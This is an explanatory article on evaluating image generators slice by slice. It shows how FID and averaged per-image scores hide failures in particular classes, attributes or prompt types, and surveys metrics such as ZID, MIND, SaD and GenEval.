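# Finding where an image generator underperforms: evaluation by region instead of one average score

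## How a set of generated images is given one score

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into a picture, often guided by a label ("koala") or a written description, called the prompt. Different random numbers produce a different picture. Researchers usually judge whether a new generator is better than an old one by a single score computed over tens of thousands of pictures. In evaluation by region, evaluators instead divide the pictures into kinds, such as dogs, street signs or faces with face paint, and measure how often the generator produces each kind, how good the results look and how much they vary.

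A generator defines a probability distribution over images, making some likely and others very unlikely. For many generators, nobody can calculate these probabilities. One example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. Evaluators instead sample, say, 50,000 images from the model and compare them with a reference set, usually real photographs but sometimes another model's output. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, reviewed more than 24 numerical measures for this comparison and found no consensus on which was best.

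### From pictures to points

Comparing pixels directly doesn't work well. Shift a photograph slightly to the left and a great many pixel values change, though a person would hardly notice. So evaluators pass each image through a network that someone has already trained for another job, and keep the list of numbers that one of its inner layers produces. This list is the image's embedding. The customary network is Inception-v3, which learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into classes, and its embedding has 2,048 numbers. A network that can tell a koala from a teapot has to give them different numbers, so images with similar content tend to end up close together. Each image becomes a point, each set of images becomes a cloud of points, and the evaluator asks how alike the two clouds are. (Another network would give different clouds, so the choice of embedding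 matters.)

The most popular answer is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They summarise each cloud by its mean and its covariance, treat it as if it were a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), and compute the distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2√(CC′))

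Here m is the average embedding of the generated images and m′ that of the reference images, so the first term is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows when the generated images as a whole are shifted away from the reference images. C and C′ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each of the 2,048 numbers in an embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If each embedding had only one number, the second term would reduce to (σ − σ′)², the squared difference between the two standard deviations. This term grows when the generated images vary too little, too much, or in different ways from the reference images. A lower FID is better, and an FID of zero means that the two sets of embeddings have the same mean and covariance.

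Heusel and colleagues checked FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as the damage increased. The face generators whose samples they print have FIDs from 500 down to 3.

The main alternative is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018). It computes the similarity between two embeddings x and y as (x·y/2048 + 1)³. The score is the average similarity within the generated set plus the average similarity within the reference set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.

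### Precision and recall

FID and KID both mix how real each picture looks with how closely the pictures match the variety of real ones, though a user might care about these separately. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) measure each on its own in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They draw a ball around every real embedding, with a radius that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls, and a high value suggests good quality. For recall, they draw the balls around the generated images instead and count the share of real images that fall inside at least one. A high value suggests variety.

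A toy case with two numbers per image shows the arithmetic. Each ball is now a circle that reaches only to the nearest neighbour. The reference set holds two cats, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and two dogs, at (10, 0) and (11, 0). Each has its nearest neighbour at distance 1, so each circle has radius 1. The generator produces four cats, at (0, ½), (1, ½), (0, −½) and (1, −½). Each is half a unit from a real cat, and so inside that cat's circle, which makes precision 4/4. The circles around the generated images also have radius 1 and contain both real cats but neither dog, so recall is 2/4. The Fréchet distance between the two clouds is 45.7, of which 25 comes from the gap between their centres and the rest from the difference in spread.

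Moving two of the generated cats to (5, 8) and (6, 8), far from any real image, lowers precision to 2/4. Recall stays at 2/4 because the other two generated cats still cover the real ones. The Fréchet distance improves slightly, to 44.5, because the moved images happen to bring the centre and spread of the generated set closer to those of the real set. Four points are too few to test FID fairly, but they do show that it measures something different from precision and recall.

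Kynkäänniemi and colleagues ran a larger test of this sort, with ten clusters of points in a plane. The real data filled five of the clusters, and a simulated generator filled first one, then two, and so on up to all ten. While the generator was filling the five real clusters, precision stayed perfect and recall equalled the fraction of them it had covered. When it moved on to the other five, recall stayed perfect and precision began to drop. For actual images, they use 50,000 real and 50,000 generated ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) later proposed variants of the two measures, called density and coverage.

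### Scores for an image and scores for a set

A per-image score rates a single image. If a scoring model gives every image a mark out of ten, the evaluator can average the marks over all the images, over the dogs, or over the dogs photographed at night. When the images are divided into separate groups, the overall average is the mean of the group averages, weighted by group size. For example, if 90% of the images average 9 and the other 10% average 4, the whole set averages 8.5, and an evaluator with the individual marks can still find the weak 10%.

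FID is a score for a set of images. A single picture has no FID, because one picture has no covariance, and the FID of a whole set is not an average of the FIDs of its parts. In the first version of the toy case, the generator made four good cats and no dogs. The Fréchet distance between generated and real cats is only 0.25, and the distance for dogs is undefined, so the full set's distance of 45.7 cannot be a weighted average of the two.

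So an evaluator who wants an FID for each kind of image has to compute each one from scratch, on far fewer images. The usual FID estimate is too high when there are few images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* demonstrates this by comparing the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The two sets should be practically indistinguishable, yet with 10,000 images the estimated FID was about 8.1 and still falling as more images were added. An FID from 500 images of dogs therefore can't be compared directly with one from 5,000 images of cats. KID doesn't have this bias, though its estimates get noisier as the number of images shrinks.

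Precision records a yes or no for each generated image, depending on whether it falls inside the ball around any real image. An evaluator can average these answers over any group of images, but each one depends on the whole reference set. Recall works the same way with the real and generated images swapped. Because a yes or no can't rank images, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues add a graded version, the realism score. For each real image, they divide the radius of its ball by its distance from the generated image, then keep the largest result. The generated image is inside at least one ball if its score is 1 or more.

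They also had to discard the half of the balls with the largest radii. Where real examples are sparse, the third-nearest neighbour is far away, so the ball is huge and a poor image that lands in it can get far too high a score. This matters when judging rare kinds of image, because real examples of them tend to be sparse.

### When there is a prompt

A text-to-image model can produce beautiful, realistic, varied pictures that don't match the prompt, and none of these measures would catch that. Evaluators have therefore added scores for agreement with the prompt and for human preference. Nearly all of these scores are computed separately for each image.

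The oldest agreement score still in wide use is CLIPScore. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine between the image and caption embeddings, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by 2.5. The score for a set is the average over its image-caption pairs. Hessel and colleagues designed the score to evaluate image captions, and others later used it to evaluate how well generated images match the captions they were made from.

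One cosine is a coarse measure of how well an image matches a prompt like "two red cups beside a blue plate". *TIFA* (2023) turns the prompt into multiple-choice questions, such as how many cups there are and what colour the plate is. A second model answers them from the image, and the image's score is the share of correct answers. VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), uses only one question, which is whether the image shows the text of the prompt. The score is the probability that a model assigns to the answer "Yes".

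Preference scores are learned from people's choices between images. For HPSv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons in which a person had picked the better of two images for the same prompt. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in most of the collection. In the basic model, each image gets a score r, and the probability that people prefer image 1 to image 2 is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and a large gap gives a probability close to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring image. Training adjusts the scoring network until these probabilities fit the choices. Ma and colleagues instead give each image a bell curve of possible scores, to allow for annotators who disagree or make mistakes. PickScore and ImageReward are older scores of the same type.

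*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) prefers these learned scores to CLIPScore because CLIPScore can miss failures of realism and fine composition. However, *Guidance Matters* (2026) points out that preference scores tend to be higher for bright, saturated pictures, because people like colourful ones.

FID is still in common use. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, describes FID and KID as common tools for ranking models, and Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, call the Fréchet distance a de facto standard. For a generator that works from class labels, *SODA* (2026) uses a procedure that was already familiar in 2019, scoring 50,000 images with FID, precision, recall and a few related metrics.

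Text-to-image papers report more metrics. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (November 2026) computes FID on 10,000 images generated from the captions of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. It also reports HPSv3, PickScore, CLIPScore and two prompt-following benchmarks. Its CLIPScore uses a different version of CLIP and multiplies by 100 instead of 2.5, so its scores aren't comparable with those in other papers. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) uses PickScore and several benchmarks made up of questions about the image.

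Benchmarks of this type become too easy as image generators improve. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that scores on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check for the things the prompt asked for, rose from 0.61 when the benchmark appeared in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Their own 801 prompts are much harder, and the best dedicated image model satisfied every requirement on only 23.9% of the prompts they could score.

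The two families of scores can contradict each other. Lee and Kim increase the number of steps that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, takes to build up a picture. The average ImageReward goes up, but the FID against COCO gets worse. This can happen because ImageReward is averaged over single pictures, while FID compares the generated set as a whole with the COCO images. A reader therefore learns little from a claim that "the score improved" without knowing which score was used.

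### Regions, slices and modes

A *region* is a part of the space of possible images, such as faces with face paint or kitchens seen from above. A region contains endlessly many images, so nobody can evaluate it directly. Evaluators instead use a *slice*, the set of images in the evaluation that fit a stated rule. The rule may be a label, a type of prompt, or membership in a *cluster*, which is a group that an algorithm forms from images with similar embeddings. A slice can match its region well or badly. For example, a cluster that is supposed to contain dogs may turn out to contain brown things on grass.

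A *mode* is a distinct type of image within a distribution, such as koalas in ImageNet. The toy generator that drew only cats had dropped a mode. In *mode collapse*, by contrast, the generator produces the type but makes nearly the same image of it each time. Heusel and colleagues describe GANs that end up with a few prototype images where the real data has variety. Precision alone won't reveal this problem, because each prototype may look good.

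Each of these failures occurs in a particular region, but Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023) observe that researchers generally compute FID, precision and recall over the entire dataset. They point out that such scores can show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, but not where in the distribution of images it improved or got worse. Their Google Research paper, *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, introduced Ravel, a system for browsing generated images cluster by cluster.

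## How a local failure disappears from the overall score

A new version of a generator can become much worse at one kind of picture, such as faces with face paint, while its overall score hardly changes. This can happen in three ways. That region may contain too few of the images for its decline to affect the score much (dilution). A change elsewhere in the set may offset the decline (cancellation). Or the score may depend only on a few summary numbers that stay the same while the images change (blindness). Averages of per-image scores suffer from dilution and cancellation, and FID suffers from all three.

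### Dilution

Take a per-image score between 0 and 1, and a region with 1% of the images. At first every kind of image averages 0.90. Then the region falls to 0.50 and everything else stays put. The new average is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.896, so a collapse of 0.40 in the region has become a dip of 0.004 overall. Even if every picture in the region scored zero, the average would still be 0.891. In general, if the region's share is w,

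change in the average = w × (change in the region) + (1 − w) × (change elsewhere).

Precision follows the same rule when the reference set stays fixed. Averaging over the region alone removes the dilution, provided the region has enough images to distinguish the drop from chance.

With FID the dilution can be far worse. Suppose the generated embeddings match the reference set, and then every embedding in the region moves by the same vector d. The average of the whole set moves by only wd, so the mean term of FID rises from zero to

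‖wd‖² = w²‖d‖².

The mean term squares the region's share, w. Suppose w is 0.01 and d, the difference between the region's real and generated means, has length 10. The mean term is 100 when computed on the region alone, but the region adds only 0.01 to the mean term of the whole set.

The covariance term changes too, and can change by more. In the simplest case, the region's average embedding matched that of the other images before the move, and the embeddings have variance v in the direction of d, uncorrelated with the other directions. The move raises that variance to v + w(1 − w)‖d‖², and the covariance term is the squared difference between the new and old standard deviations. In the example, this is 0.002 if v was 100, 0.17 if v was 1, and 0.99 if v was 0.

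The amount that a local failure can add to the Fréchet distance also has an upper limit. Lee and Kim describe this distance as a transport cost, meaning the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one Gaussian into the other. It can never exceed the transport cost between the two actual sets of embeddings. Here, moving 1% of the points back by 10 units would repair the failure, which gives an average squared distance of 0.01 × 100 = 1. The failure therefore adds at least w²‖d‖², or 0.01, and at most w‖d‖², or 1. The FIDs of the best ImageNet generators now differ by hundredths or tenths, so an increase of 1 would be obvious, but an increase of 0.01 would not.

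### Cancellation

In the per-image example, a gain from 0.900 to 0.905 elsewhere is enough to hide the collapse. The overall average rises to 0.901, so the new model looks slightly better than the old one.

FID can improve even when nothing else in the set gets better. Real generators never match the reference set exactly, so suppose the generated average is already off by a vector a. After the region moves, the mean term is

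‖a + wd‖² = ‖a‖² + 2w a·d + w²‖d‖².

The middle term is negative whenever d points at least partly against the existing error a. Let a have length 1, with w and d as before. The mean term then rises from 1 to 1.21 if d points the same way as a, and falls to 0.81 if d points the opposite way. It falls whenever the angle between d and a is more than about 93 degrees.

In an example with one number per image, both terms of the FID improve when one region fails. The reference images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generated images have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so they are off-centre and vary too little, and the FID is 1² + (1 − 2)² = 2. If 1% of the generated images, a region centred on 1, move to around −9, they land four and a half standard deviations from the reference mean, where there are practically no real images. The generated mean falls to 0.9 and the standard deviation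 rises to 1.41. Both are now closer to the reference values, so the FID drops to about 1.16.

The two terms of FID can also move in opposite directions. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan built pairs of synthetic faces that were nearly identical except for one attribute, such as a hat or hair length. From these pairs they assembled two sets of faces and varied the difference in the share with the attribute from 0 to 100%. As the difference grew, the sets' means moved apart and the mean term rose. But each set also became more uniform, which reduced the covariance term and offset part of the rise.

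Lee and Kim measured cancellation in a real generator. They split FID into contributions from 2,048 perpendicular directions in embedding space, which add up exactly to the total, and followed these as Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from 15 to 50 steps per picture, the change that improves ImageReward but worsens FID against COCO. The contributions of the 440 or so directions with the largest share of FID rose by 1.62 times the net increase, while those of the remaining directions fell by 0.62 times the net increase. So improvements in some directions hid more than a third of the deterioration in others. (A direction is not a region, since many kinds of image can move along the same direction, but the bookkeeping is similar.)

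About two thirds of the net increase came from a single direction. Lee and Kim compared it with a list of photographic concepts and found that it runs roughly from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject. With more steps, the generated images move towards simple subjects and away from COCO's cluttered scenes. This explains much of the contradiction between the two scores.

Whether such a change improves FID depends on the reference set. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, varied the number of steps in the same way with six reference sets. More steps generally raised ImageReward. FID improved on the two sets of faces, where the real images are similar, and worsened on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of scene. FID mostly followed precision on the face sets and followed recall more closely on the three varied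 sets. So on a varied reference set, a loss of variety can outweigh a gain in quality. Six datasets and one generator are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that the same change can improve FID on one reference set and worsen it on another.

### Blindness beyond two moments

A local failure that is diluted or cancelled out still contributes to the sum. Other failures contribute nothing because they leave the mean and covariance unchanged, and FID depends only on these first two moments of a distribution.

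In another example with one number per image, an eighth of the reference images have the value −2, three quarters have 0 and an eighth have 2. The generator makes only images with the values −1 and 1, half of each, so it produces none of the three real types. Yet both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is exactly zero. KID is also zero, apart from sampling noise, because it depends only on moments up to the third, which are the same for both sets.

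Chen proves that for every distribution with nonzero covariance, there is a different one with the same mean and covariance. If real and generated embeddings were Gaussian, this would not be a problem, because the mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian. But *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that both are often skewed, with several peaks. This is what one would expect of a collection with many distinct kinds of image.

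Chen then did the same with actual pixels, starting from 512 images of random noise, 64 pixels on each side, and adjusting them step by step until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a fresh set of real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference set. A lower FID is normally read as better, so the noise would be rated above the real photographs. The same procedure on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real pictures. KID didn't reveal the problem either, since it was practically zero for both the noise and the real photographs.

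The real photographs score so badly because FID is biased on small samples such as these 512 images. The comparison also favors the noise, because Chen fitted it to the same reference set used for scoring. But small samples can't be the whole explanation. In a second test, Chen drew artificial embeddings from a distribution with two peaks and the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 embeddings. With 25,000 embeddings in each set, the artificial ones had an FID of 2.00 and the real ones had 1.99.

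An older experiment found a similar problem in the output of a working generator. In *Multiclass non-Adversarial Image Synthesis with Application to Classification from Very Small Sample*, Winter and Weinshall (2020) used a generator whose input numbers fell into clusters, each producing one type of object. They made two artificial versions of CIFAR-10. For the "concentrated" version, they took inputs close to the centre of each cluster, so the pictures within a class looked much alike. For the "sparse" version, they spread the inputs widely over the same clusters. They then trained a classifier on each version and tested it on real photographs. The classifier trained on the concentrated version did clearly worse, even though the two versions had nearly the same FID.

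FID does respond to variety within classes, which is part of the overall covariance, so Winter and Weinshall go a little too far in concluding that a single Gaussian cannot capture it. But the response may be small if most of the variation lies between classes. The concentrated pictures may also have been more typical of their class, so that better quality partly offset the loss of variety. Either way, the near-collapse of every class at once made little difference to FID. Computing FID separately for each class would remove the variation between classes that may have masked the near-collapse.

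### Failures that never reach the embedding

All these scores compare embeddings, so a flaw that the embedding network doesn't capture never reaches the mean. Kabra and Balakrishnan took real photographs of faces and blurred one part of the face in every picture. Blurring the eyes barely changed FID. Averaging with unflawed pictures can't explain this, because every picture had the flaw. When Kabra and Balakrishnan computed the same distance with CLIP embeddings, it changed no matter which part of the face they blurred.

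Training can make this worse. Some generators are now trained to lower the Fréchet distance directly, which can push them toward flaws that the embedding network can't detect. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the danger by learning one fixed noise pattern and adding it to all of a generator's images. The pattern visibly spoils the images but improves the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate run, the paper trains a generator to lower the Fréchet distance between Inception embeddings. Over 25,000 training steps, this distance fell by 29.4%, while the Fréchet distance between CLIP embeddings rose by 8.5%. The two distances use the same formula and differ only in the embedding network, so much of what FID missed here was lost in the embedding.

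Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found the same thing on a larger scale. Real ImageNet photographs outside the reference set have an FID of 1.68. Several of the team's generators score below 0.8, which makes them better than real photographs by FID. Yet people comparing pairs of pictures preferred the real photographs even to the best generator's output. The team therefore also computes the Fréchet distance with six networks, divides each result by the distance for real photographs, and averages the six ratios. One of the generators improved from 3.71 to 0.76 on FID but worsened from 15.65 to 22.48 on this broader score, where real photographs score 1. Using several networks reduces the effect of any one network's blind spots, but it doesn't reduce dilution, and each of the six distances still depends on only two moments.

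### A test with a direction

Chen proposes replacing FID with ZID, which produces a score for ranking, a p-value, and often an indication of whether the generated images vary too little or too much.

ZID pools the real and generated embeddings and measures how similar the images within each set are. It then randomly shuffles the "real" and "generated" labels many times, recalculating the similarities each time, to estimate what they would be if both sets came from the same distribution. If the images within both sets are more alike than they are after shuffling, the sets lie in different parts of the embedding space. If only the generated images are unusually alike, the generated set has too little variety. If only the real images are, it has too much.

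Chen measures similarity in three ways, one based on each image's nearest neighbours and two based on distances at different scales. Each gives one number for a difference in place and one for a difference in variety. The ZID score combines these six numbers so that one large number is enough to raise it and none can cancel another. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the true one, whose score is at least as large as the true labelling's. With 499 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/500, or 0.002. ZID gives a direction only when all the variety measures that respond clearly agree.

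The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for fresh real photographs, and none of the 499 shuffles came close to 17.2. Chen treats the resulting p-value as descriptive only, because the noise had been fitted to the reference set and so wasn't an independent sample. ZID assigned no direction here; the noise images were too alike at one scale and too different at another.

Knowing whether images are too varied or not varied enough is more useful with an ordinary generator. Chen varied the guidance of DiT-XL/2, a model that generates images from ImageNet class labels. Guidance controls how strongly the picture follows the label. For one class, FID was nearly the same at the weakest guidance (121.0) and the strongest (121.3), but recall fell from 0.73 to 0.11. In all six classes tested, ZID labelled the weak-guidance images as too varied and the strong-guidance images as not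 varied enough.

However, a ZID result that shows too little variety applies to the whole set, so an evaluator who runs it on a mixed collection won't learn whether the faces or the street signs collapsed. Chen could draw conclusions about single classes only because each comparison contained one class. A small region also makes up a small part of the similarities that ZID adds up, so a failure there is still diluted in the overall score.

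ZID is not always more sensitive than FID. Chen removed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes from a sample of 200 embeddings and measured how often each method detected the change, allowing each a false alarm rate of 5%. FID detected it in 93% of trials and ZID in 85%. With half of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes missing, the figures were 94% and 80%. FID is therefore good at detecting missing types of image when they make up a large share of the total. But when Chen instead moved all the CIFAR-10 embeddings 5% closer to their average, FID detected the change in only 8% of trials, compared with 97% for ZID.

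### The case for one number

A single score is still useful for ranking models. Someone choosing among forty saved versions of a model needs to put them in order, and scores by region usually won't do that, because one version will be better at dogs and another at kitchens. Lee and Kim criticize FID but grant that a single score makes models easy to compare and so encourages competition and progress. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends automated scores as a reproducible baseline when large studies with human judges are impractical, though it adds that people often use FID without checking its limits.

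A single score can also be stable and take little computation. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, keeps the single score but changes how it is calculated. The method projects all the embeddings onto a random line, sorts the real and generated values separately, and pairs them in order. The score is the squared gap between pairs, averaged over many lines and rescaled. If enough lines are used, two different distributions can't score zero just because their means and covariances match. Berthet and colleagues find that 5,000 images are enough where FID usually takes 50,000, and that the calculation is over 100 times faster. In their comparison of generated and real images, their score needed 5,000 images to distinguish the two reliably, while FID needed more than 10,000.

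This largely fixes the insensitivity to higher moments. Dilution remains, because a region with 1% of the images supplies only about 1% of the values on each line. MIND also isn't sensitive to every change. In Chen's test with the 5% contraction, it detected the change in just 18% of trials. Dividing the images by region would make the scores somewhat less stable, since each would be based on far fewer images.

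The average also weights each region by its share of the test images. This is sensible for a developer who cares about the typical picture, for whom a loss of 0.004 is small, but it is a bad choice for users who mostly want pictures from the region that collapsed.

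## Dividing images by labels, attributes or prompt types

Evaluators often divide images into slices using a rule that existed before anyone saw a score. The rule may be based on the class the generator was told to draw, an attribute such as eyeglasses, the type of prompt, or the part of the world a photograph comes from.

### FID for each class

Many generators take a class label as input, so their images are already sorted by class. The evaluator can compute a separate FID for each class, such as koalas or teapots. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, average these into a within-class FID, which rises when images of a class look wrong or vary too little. They also compute a between-class FID, which compares the average embeddings of the generated classes with those of the real classes.

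An example with one number per image shows what the overall FID can miss. Half the images are dogs and half are street signs, and both classes have mean 0. Among the real images, the dogs have a standard deviation of 1 and the signs 7. The generator gives both classes a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the whole set is 25 either way, because (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the overall FID is zero. But the FID is (1 − 5)² = 16 for dogs and (7 − 5)² = 4 for signs, which makes the within-class FID 10. (Benny and colleagues give a similar example that doesn't quite work, because they average the standard deviations instead of the variances.)

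They prove that the overall FID cannot exceed the sum of the two class-based scores. The transport cost from the previous section explains why the overall score looks better. Within-class FID only allows generated dogs to move to real dogs. The overall FID has no such limit, so the overall cost can only be lower or equal. If both sets contain the classes in the same proportions, the within-class FID alone is therefore an upper bound on the overall FID.

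A generator can have a good overall FID but a poor within-class FID. Benny and colleagues compared four generators on CIFAR-10, dividing every FID by the number of features used, so the values are smaller than usual. SGAN had an overall FID of 4.46, close to the best score of 4.23, but its within-class FID was 17.07, against 6.84 for the best generator. Its images were passable, but a classifier recognised the requested class in only 11% of them, which is about what guessing would achieve with ten classes.

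They then looked at single classes from BigGAN, at the time a leading generator for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Images from the classes with the best FIDs closely resembled the real photographs, while those from the worst classes did not resemble their target at all. Some classes, such as "digital clock", scored badly because of mode collapse. Classifier accuracy ranked the classes differently. "Notebook" and "monitor" were near the bottom because they are hard to tell apart, though their images looked better than those from the classes with the worst FIDs.

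ImageNet's validation set has only 50 real images per class. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 directions around their average, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers, and Benny and colleagues found the resulting scores very unstable. They instead picked 50 of the 2,048 numbers at random, computed FID on those, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Real training photographs still scored 4.15 within classes, compared with 0.11 overall. Most of the 4.15 presumably comes from the small samples, since these are real pictures. This bias is larger for classes whose images vary more, so it can distort a ranking of the classes.

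An average score also depends on how the classes are weighted. Suppose dogs make up 90% of the images and have an FID of 5, while koalas make up 10% and have an FID of 50. Weighting by frequency gives 9.5, and weighting both classes equally gives 27.5. Benny and colleagues consider either average valid, depending on the objective. Publishing both class scores avoids having to choose a weighting.

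### A class average that prefers the collapsed model

Scoring each class separately doesn't help if the embedding doesn't capture the failure. *NoisyTwins* (Rangwani, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two generators trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have only five or six training images. One had collapsed, producing nearly identical pictures for many of the rare classes, while the paper's own model produced varied ones. The varied model had higher recall (0.49 versus 0.33), but the collapsed model had the better (lower) mean class FID (243.88 versus 257.29).

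Using CLIP embeddings instead of Inception's reversed the order, with the collapsed model scoring 41.20 and the varied one 39.37. Rangwani and colleagues conclude that the CLIP version is reliable, which is a bit strong for a gap of about 4%. On their other large dataset, of plant and animal species, the same two methods scored almost the same (31.43 and 31.50), although recall again favoured the second. The result is still a good reason to compute class scores with more than one embedding.

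The clearest failure was in their smallest experiment, which used a version of CIFAR-10 where the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. One training method never learned the rare classes and generated common ones instead, such as cars when asked for trucks. Its overall FID was 19.97, much better than the baseline's 31.73, but the two were almost equal on mean class FID with CLIP embeddings, at 11.35 and 11.59.

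### Attributes

A class label puts each image in one group, but a face can have glasses, a beard and a hat at once. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (Kim, Kwon and Uh, 2024) therefore measures how strongly each attribute appears in each image and compares the distribution of these strengths in the generated images with that in the training images.

The method starts with a list of attributes, usually 20. A person can write the list, or it can be made from the words a captioning model uses most often to describe the training images. To measure the strength of an attribute such as "eyeglasses" in an image, the method subtracts the average embedding of the training images from the image's embedding, and the average embedding of the attributes from the word's embedding. The strength is 100 times the cosine between the two resulting vectors. The averages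 are subtracted because plain CLIPScore, the similarity between the image and the word, gives scores in a narrow range and often scores opposite attributes similarly.

Each attribute now has two distributions of strengths: p for the training images and q for the generated ones. Kim and colleagues estimate both as smooth curves and compare them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = ∫ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)) ds,

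which is zero when the curves are identical and grows as they separate. For a simple yes-or-no attribute, if half the training faces smile, the divergence is 0.02 when 60% of the generated faces smile and 0.22 when 80% do. The average over all attributes is the Single-attribute Divergence, or SaD. Comparing the mean strengths then shows whether the generator produces too much of an attribute or too little.

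Paired-attribute Divergence (PaD) does the same with the joint distribution of two attributes and averages over all pairs. Kim and colleagues tested it on three sets of 10,000 celebrity photographs with equal numbers of men, women and eyeglasses. Only men wore the glasses in sets A and B, and only women did in set C. SaD was almost the same between A and B (1.52) as between A and C (1.51), as it should be, since each attribute was equally common in all three sets. The divergence for the pair "men" and "eyeglasses" was 5.68 between A and B but 251.34 between A and C. The average over all 190 pairs rose only from 6.14 to 9.60 because averaging again diluted the difference, so it is useful to check the individual pairs as well as the average.

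The method found failures in real generators too. ProjectedGAN had good precision, recall and FID on faces, but it had the worst SaD and PaD of the eight models tested, and some of the babies it generated had beards. Kim and colleagues also generated 30,000 images from COCO captions with two versions of Stable Diffusion. SaD was worse for version 2.1 (48.23) than for version 1.5 (24.37), although version 2.1 reportedly has the better FID. The largest shortfalls in version 2.1 were in plates, persons and groups of people.

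SaD and PaD become stable only at about 50,000 images, so they are hard to apply within a small slice. Both also measure a generator against the training set as the ideal, so if nearly all the doctors in the training photographs are men, a generator that copies this scores well.

### Scoring attributes one at a time

In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how Kim and colleagues measure strength. If the list contains only "eyeglasses" and "hat", the average of the two words lies halfway between them, so after the subtraction they point in opposite directions. An image that scores 20 for eyeglasses must then score −20 for a hat, even if the person is wearing both. Longer lists don't force such exact opposites, but adding or removing one attribute can still change the scores of the others a lot.

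RA-CLIPScore avoids this by scoring each attribute against its own absence. It compares the image with two sentences, "This is a photo of eyeglasses" and "This is a photo without eyeglasses", and turns the two similarities into a relative score between 0 and 1. It scores small patches as well as the whole image, because glasses cover only a small part of a face. It then smooths the patch scores using CLIP's connections between patches and adds up the scores, with more weight on patches that resemble the positive sentence. CLIP is known to handle words like "without" poorly, but Lu and colleagues argue that the two sentences only need to differ in a meaningful direction.

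RA-CLIPScore improved accuracy modestly on one basic test, which involved classifying face attributes when the list also contained irrelevant ones such as "giraffe" and "sofa". It scored 79.75%, compared with 79.44% for plain CLIPScore and 79.30% for the method of Kim and colleagues. In a version of the eyeglasses test, the single-attribute divergence for eyeglasses rose from 4.52 to 693.97 when the women wore the glasses. Lu and colleagues count this as greater sensitivity. But if the sets contained the same number of glasses, as in the original test, a single-attribute score should have changed little, and the jump would mean that the eyeglasses score also depends on who is wearing them.

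Their ImageNet results show how unevenly errors can be spread. They report the mean SaD across classes and its standard deviation:

| Generator | FID | Mean SaD | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.91 | 0.77 | 8.67 |
| LDM | 4.23 | 362.92 | 1114.33 |
| BigGAN | 7.94 | 430.07 | 1339.78 |

FID and mean SaD rank the three generators in the same order, but FID doesn't show whether the divergence is concentrated in a few classes. StyleGAN-XL's standard deviation across classes is eleven times its mean. Because a divergence can't be negative, this is only possible if a few classes account for almost all of it. The same ratio would result if 8 of the 1,000 classes shared all the divergence equally and the other 992 had none. For each of the other two generators, the equivalent number is about 95 classes.

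The patch scores also show where in the picture an object tends to appear. BigGAN usually draws electric guitars at about 45 degrees, while guitars in real photographs have more varied poses. LDM places burritos too high in the frame.

### Types of prompt

Text-to-image benchmarks are usually already divided into slices, because their designers write prompts to test particular abilities. *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) sorts its 553 prompts into six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position and colour binding (giving each of two objects its own colour). Each category's score is the share of its images that pass.

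These scores show clear weaknesses in older models. *DraCo* (2025) lists an overall score of 0.55 for SDXL, an open model from 2023, with 0.98 on single objects but only 0.39 on counting, 0.23 on colour binding and 0.15 on position. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly revises an image until it fits the prompt, scores 0.94 overall, with 1.00 on two objects and 0.98 on colours.

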